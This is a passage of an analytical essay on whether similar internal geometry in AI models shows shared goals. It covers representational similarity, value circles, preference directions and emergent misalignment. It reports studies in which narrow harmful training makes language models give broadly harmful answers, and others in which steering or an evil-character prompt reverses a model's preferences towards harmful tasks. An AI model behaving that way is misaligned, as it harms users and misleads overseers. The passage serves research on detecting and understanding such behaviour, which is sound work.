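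A successful transfer is better evidence of a shared concept than a high similarity score. Two models that only detect fur would probably pass a transfer test that only involved naming animals. But an experimenter can choose an effect that fur detection wouldn't produce, such as making a language model infer that the animal under discussion barks. If a direction mapped from one model to the other had several such effects without changing unrelated answers, a coincidence in how the two models arrange photographs would be a poor explanation for those effects.

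Researchers can't run comparable tests on people. Surgeons can stimulate brain tissue with electrodes, and magnetic pulses can disturb a region through the skull, but both methods affect many neurons at once and can't impose a chosen pattern of activity on them. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes methods that align brain scans from different people who received the same stimuli, but these methods translate between recordings without changing brain activity. When a model's geometry matches a person's, researchers can therefore test whether the model uses the matching structure, but they have little direct evidence about whether the person does.

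## Why shared concepts do not establish shared goals

An arsonist and a firefighter share the concept of fire but have different goals. Evaluative concepts such as good, harmful and fair are a harder case, because representing something as good seems closer to wanting it than representing it as burning does.

### Judging something good and wanting it

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes round the shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if both say butter and the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list, whereas the shopper should change what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, whereas a desire is a reason to make the world fit it. The difference lies in how each man uses his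 list, so it can't be found by reading the lists.

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Someone who believes there is water in the next room will go there for it only if they are thirsty. On the usual modern version of his view, this is also true of beliefs about what is good, so someone could believe that giving to charity is good without wanting to give. If that is right, two systems could agree completely about what is good and have no goals in common.

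Thomas Nagel and John McDowell held that some judgements motivate by themselves. If someone says they ought to help a drowning child but feels no inclination to do so, we doubt that they mean it. Opponents reply that a severely depressed person may judge that seeing friends would be good but feel no inclination to see them. Defenders can answer that such judgements motivate people only when they are well, or that the depressed person no longer thinks of seeing friends in the same way.

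Two people can share the concept of good and still make opposite judgements with it. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong and someone who thinks it is fine both have the concept of wrongness, since otherwise they wouldn't be disagreeing. So even if judging something good always motivates whoever makes the judgement, two systems that share the concept share a goal only if they also apply it to the same things.

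### Opposite scores with the same distances

Suppose two agents have identical hidden states for three options. Each turns these states into a score for each option and picks the option with the highest score, but the second agent's readout has the opposite sign.

| Option | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Put out the fire | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Watch | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Add fuel | −0.5 | 0.5 |

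The distances between the scores are 0.7, 1.4 and 0.7 for both agents, so RSA gives a perfect match. Linear CKA does too, because it compares the products of each agent's centred scores. These scores are 0.7, 0 and −0.7 for the first agent and −0.7, 0 and 0.7 for the second, so their products are the same. Both indices therefore give a perfect match in every layer, including the one that carries value, although the first agent puts out the fire and the second adds fuel.

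Both agents could also use the first column of scores, with the second agent choosing the action that scores lowest. Their score layers would then be identical. The second agent might judge adding fuel to be the worst action and do it anyway, or it might use low scores to represent good actions. A functional-role theorist would favour the second description, but the distances are consistent with both.

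The example depends on a complete reversal, and real opponents usually agree about a lot. Both agents might want to avoid running out of power, for instance. If each gives that outcome a score of −0.8, the correlation between their distances falls from 1 to −0.44. So geometry can reveal a conflict if the tested options include some on which the agents agree. (This works when researchers compare the scores alone. In a layer that also encodes many other things, the scores might account for too little of the variance to affect the index.)

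Researchers can also determine the sign with a map between the two systems. They would fit the map on other features where they already know how both agents choose, such as full and empty batteries, so that "better" in one agent corresponds to "better" in the other. For putting out the fire, the map turns the first agent's score into 0.9, while the second agent's own score is −0.9. A map fitted only on features that don't affect either agent's choices would not determine the sign, just as mathematics problems did not help map refusal.

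An intervention can then confirm the result. Raising the second agent's score for putting out the fire by 2, from −0.9 to 1.1, should make that agent put out the fire. This suggests that goals can be compared despite the sign flip, but the comparison uses evidence about what the agents choose, which the original similarity score did not contain.

### One preference direction for opposite preferences

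In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered the language model Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and recorded which it chose. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, a number that predicts how often the model picks it. They found a direction in the model's internal states that predicted the utilities of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87. Adding this direction to the internal states at the words of one task, and subtracting it at the words of the other, raised the chance of the model choosing the first task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

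The researchers then told the model to play an evil character. When the model was in its default assistant role, its responses to harmful requests scored 4.52 lower along this direction than its responses to harmless ones. In the evil role, they scored 1.15 higher. A probe trained on a separate text-encoding model's states for the same conversations showed no such reversal, so the wording probably doesn't explain the change. The same direction also steered the choices of all six other characters they tested.

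Gilg and colleagues set three conditions for calling a representation evaluative. It must predict what the model prefers, change when the preference changes, and alter the model's choices when researchers steer along it. These conditions provide some evidence of the representation's direction of fit, because a state that meets the third does more than describe. But the assistant and the evil character partly share the evaluative direction while disagreeing about harm. The direction seems to encode how attractive a task is to whichever character is current. Finding such a direction in two systems would therefore suggest that they evaluate options in a similar way, but it would not show that they prefer the same options.

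The reversal is less complete than in the fire example. The two characters' utilities have a correlation of only −0.15, and the assistant's direction predicted the evil character's utilities at only 0.24. Both characters are also roles of one network, so the result doesn't show that separately trained models would share a direction.

### The circle of human values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether language models have the same arrangement. They used a version with 20 values, which are 18 degrees apart, so the theory predicts a similarity between values $a$ and $b$ of

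$$\cos(18^\circ\times\text{number of steps from }a\text{ to }b)$$

The predicted similarity is 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. For each value, the researchers sampled 200 questions, each with one answer that expressed the value and one neutral answer. They used these to find steering vectors, then correlated the similarities among the vectors with the predicted similarities. The table gives the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B.

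| How they found the vectors | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Average difference between the two kinds of answer | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| The same, using sparse features of the activations | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Optimising the vector for its effect on answers (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

As the theory predicts, steering towards one value with vectors based on average differences also made the model choose answers expressing compatible values more often and answers expressing opposing values less often. The optimised vectors steered the model towards the target value about as well, but their effects on other values hardly matched the circle. Researchers can therefore steer a model's choices on a value with vectors that have almost none of the human geometry.

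Even a perfect match with the circle would not show which values a model holds. According to Schwartz's theory, people with very different priorities share the same circle. Someone who lives for power and someone who lives for others will both find it hard to pursue power and serve others at the same time. The match also weakens after instruction training, the stage at which developers try to give a model particular values. One would expect this if the circle mainly reflects knowledge, learned from text, of how people's values fit together. Another possible explanation is that instruction training gives a model values that are organised in a less human way.

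### Training on one value to change another

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, connected the geometry of values more closely to behaviour. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and trained four other language models on 49 of them, one value at a time, using two training methods. They then tested each trained model in scenarios where two values recommend different actions. If a model acts on some other value in a share $a$ of the relevant scenarios before training and $a'$ after it, the effect of the training on that value is

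$$G=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a}&\text{if }a'\ge a\\[2ex]\dfrac{a'-a}{a}&\text{if }a'<a\end{cases}$$

For example, a rise from 60 to 70 per cent gives 0.25, and a fall from 60 to 45 per cent gives −0.25.

They also computed a vector for each value by subtracting a model's average state for answers that oppose the value from its average state for answers that support it. The similarity between two values' vectors predicted the effects of training with a rank correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for the similarity between written descriptions of the values. This is good evidence that the geometry is related to how a model learns to behave. But vector similarity leaves most of the variation unexplained, since a symmetric measure could in principle reach a correlation of about 0.89.

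The similarities among the 66 values had an average correlation of 0.84 across models and training methods. Liu and colleagues take this as initial evidence that models share a space of values. But, as in the fire example, the comparison can't detect a complete reversal, because reversing all 66 of one model's vectors would leave every similarity unchanged. The correlation also doesn't measure how strongly either model favours any of the values.

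### Moral judgements that affect prices

A model can agree with people about morality while relating it differently to other kinds of value. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about good and bad deeds and made four versions of each, with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of grammar were almost unrelated to their ratings of morality (correlation 0.05), but for the model Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 and that of a sentence about paying for clean water 9.29.

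In a second set of sentences, each deed had a watch or clock of known price in the background. Qwen's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with morality and only 0.24 with actual prices. The scale may have contributed, because it ran up to $1 million, while the objects in the published examples cost between $25 and $7,500. Large commercial models kept grammar and morality separate, but several, like Qwen, mixed morality with price.

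Qwen's moral ratings, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. A comparison limited to moral judgements would have shown an almost perfect match and missed the difference. The cause of the mixing is at least partly internal. When Cho and colleagues reversed the model's states along the direction for morality, the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, though removing the direction had no reliable effect. They leave open whether the mixing affects what models choose to do, so the study is evidence about how models judge value more than about their goals.

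### Similar models cooperate more

Models with similar internal geometry work together well, as one might expect if similar geometry came with shared goals. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* covers 23 models in 276 pairings, including each model with itself, and measures similarity with CKA on ordinary text. In a word-guessing game, the most similar pairs made about 66 per cent more correct guesses than the least similar ones. Similar pairs also earned more in games about sharing money, but they produced less varied stories and poems together.

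Shared understanding explains these results at least as well as shared goals. The instructions for the guessing game give both players the same goal, so pairs of models differ in how well one interprets the other's hint. The effects were also strongest for similarity in the first third of the layers, which the researchers attribute to a shared grasp of words and their meanings.

The money games come closer to testing goals. In one, each player decides how much to pay into a common pot, which grows by 30 per cent and is then split equally. Each dollar paid in returns only 65 cents to the payer, so a selfish player should pay nothing. Pairs of similar models still did better after the researchers controlled for how similar the two models' choices were. However, the players saw each other's choices and reasoning after every round, so models that understood each other better may have found it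 easier to coordinate.

Wanting the same thing can lead to conflict. Immanuel Kant mentions a story in which King Francis I says that he and his brother Charles want the same thing, Milan. The two kings describe their desires in the same words, but they want different outcomes because each wants Milan for himself. In one bargaining game, two players each demand a share of a dollar, and neither gets anything if the demands add up to more than a dollar. Two players who each want as much as possible for themselves have matching goals in the same sense as the kings, but if both demand 80 cents, both get nothing.

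### Models that misbehave in similar ways

Work on emergent misalignment comes closer to finding shared structure behind behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Soligo and colleagues then found similar internal directions in models trained on different kinds of harmful examples, and used directions from one model to suppress misbehaviour in another.

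In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether emergently misaligned models also use the same components. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. In each copy, they looked for the attention heads (components that move information between words) that contributed most to the harmful direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all the copies. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the original model.

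| Training examples | Harmful answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The researchers also moved the output of the three shared heads from one copy to another. On average, this reproduced 59 to 119 per cent of the effect that the receiving copy's own heads had on its preference for harmful answers. The experiments used only nine prompts, but they show that the shared components help cause the behaviour.

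The three copies started from the same model, which may explain much of what they share. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a larger Qwen model before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model identical answers, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and compared its internal states. The differences gave a small set of directions that were similar across four unrelated topics. Blocking these directions during harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, though it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. Harmful training therefore seems to strengthen something already present in the model, which all its copies would inherit.

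Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open-weight models. This suggests that harmful training changes different models in similar ways, but it doesn't show that a direction from one model would work in another.

Models can share a direction for harmful behaviour without sharing a consistent character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained copies of one model on six kinds of harmful example. The directions for harmful behaviour in the medical copy and in the copies trained on legal and security advice had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.72. When asked whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned system fitted it better, the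 medical copy nearly always chose the misaligned one, while the legal and security copies always chose the aligned one. Yet the legal and security copies gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to over 90 per cent of the test questions. A model's description of itself may be wrong, so this doesn't prove that the copies have different goals, but it counts against treating the shared direction as a shared malicious character.

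*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) suggests that harmful training damages the states that keep different characters apart. After such training, models from four families gave more extreme and less stable answers when playing a role. If this is right, the similarity between misaligned models may partly reflect this kind of breakdown, which doesn't require a shared goal.

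Counting harmful answers also can't distinguish a habit of giving bad advice from an attempt to hurt people. One way to separate them would be to tell the model that the user always does the opposite of what it recommends. A model trying to harm the user should then give good advice, while a model with a habit of giving bad advice would probably keep giving it.

### Making values easier to learn

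The best evidence that human-like geometry helps with values is still Wynn and Sucholutsky's finding that agents with a more human-like similarity structure learn human values more safely and generalise better. In their main experiment, each agent received a fixed table of similarities from a language model, covering 50 actions, and learned only how to score the actions. It practised on 25, and the researchers tested it on the other 25.

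The advantage depended on what the agents had to learn. Human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new actions when the ratings measured an action's difficulty. They were also not the best choice in a control task where the reward was the number of characters in the description. When nine language models played the game directly, their similarity to people correlated only 0.1 with reward, probably because they seldom chose a bad action.

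The mathematics explains both why a human-like table helps and why it isn't enough. For one of the learning methods they analyse, the predicted ratings of new actions are

$$\hat y=K_*^{\top}K^{-1}y$$

where $y$ contains the ratings of the actions already tried, $K$ the similarities among those actions, and $K_*$ their similarities to the new ones. Suppose the agent has tried only stealing sweets, and stealing money has a similarity of 0.8 to it. If people rate stealing sweets at −1, the agent predicts −0.8 for stealing money, and can avoid it without trying it.

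But if the trainer reverses every rating, $y$ becomes $-y$ and the predictions become $-\hat y$. After a rating of +1 for stealing sweets, the agent predicts +0.8 for stealing money. Human-like geometry helps an agent learn human values and their opposite equally fast, so the geometry can't show which the agent has learned. Wynn and Sucholutsky describe human-like representations as "helpful (although not sufficient)".

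Learning someone's values also differs from adopting them. A swindler who quickly works out what a victim cares about has learned the victim's values in the sense these experiments measure, but uses that knowledge for other ends. If Rane and colleagues are right that an AI system must share people's concepts before it can share their values, human-like geometry may be evidence that the system meets one requirement. The reward still determines which values the agent learns to act on.

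### What evidence of a shared goal would look like

A useful test of whether two systems share a goal changes their circumstances so that different goals would lead to different actions. Suppose two robots carry medicine to a clinic every day, one to get it to the patients and the other to reach the clinic. If someone blocks the road, both will look for a detour, which suggests that each has a goal but not that they have the same one. If the patients move to a school, only the first robot should go there.

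Matching choices are evidence of a shared goal only if robots with different goals would sometimes choose differently. Suppose two robots with the same goal always make the same choice, while two with different goals have a 50% chance of doing so in each test, independently of the other tests. Ten matching choices then multiply the odds of a shared goal by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. If all the goals the robots might have lead to the same action in every test, matching choices do not change those odds, however many tests the robots take.

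Matching choices can still have different causes, so researchers would also need to show that a shared internal structure drives them:

1. Find a state in the first robot that seems to represent its goal, and show that changing the state changes where it goes.
2. Fit a map to the second robot on other material, including choices whose order of preference is already known, so that the sign is right.
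3. Carry the change over to the second robot, and check that it heads for the same new destination, including when its usual route is blocked.
4. Repeat with random changes of the same size, which should not have this effect.

Success could still mean the researchers changed a belief rather than a goal, because a robot that wrongly believes the patients are at the school will also go there. Direction of fit suggests testing this by showing the robot that the patients are still at the clinic. The robot should correct its belief and turn back if the intervention changed only where it believes the patients are, but carry on if the intervention gave it the goal of taking medicine to the school.

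For language models, such tests would also have to cover different roles. Gemma's preference for harmful tasks appeared only when it was prompted to play an evil character. Two models could therefore make the same choices in their default roles but opposite choices after a prompt not used in testing.
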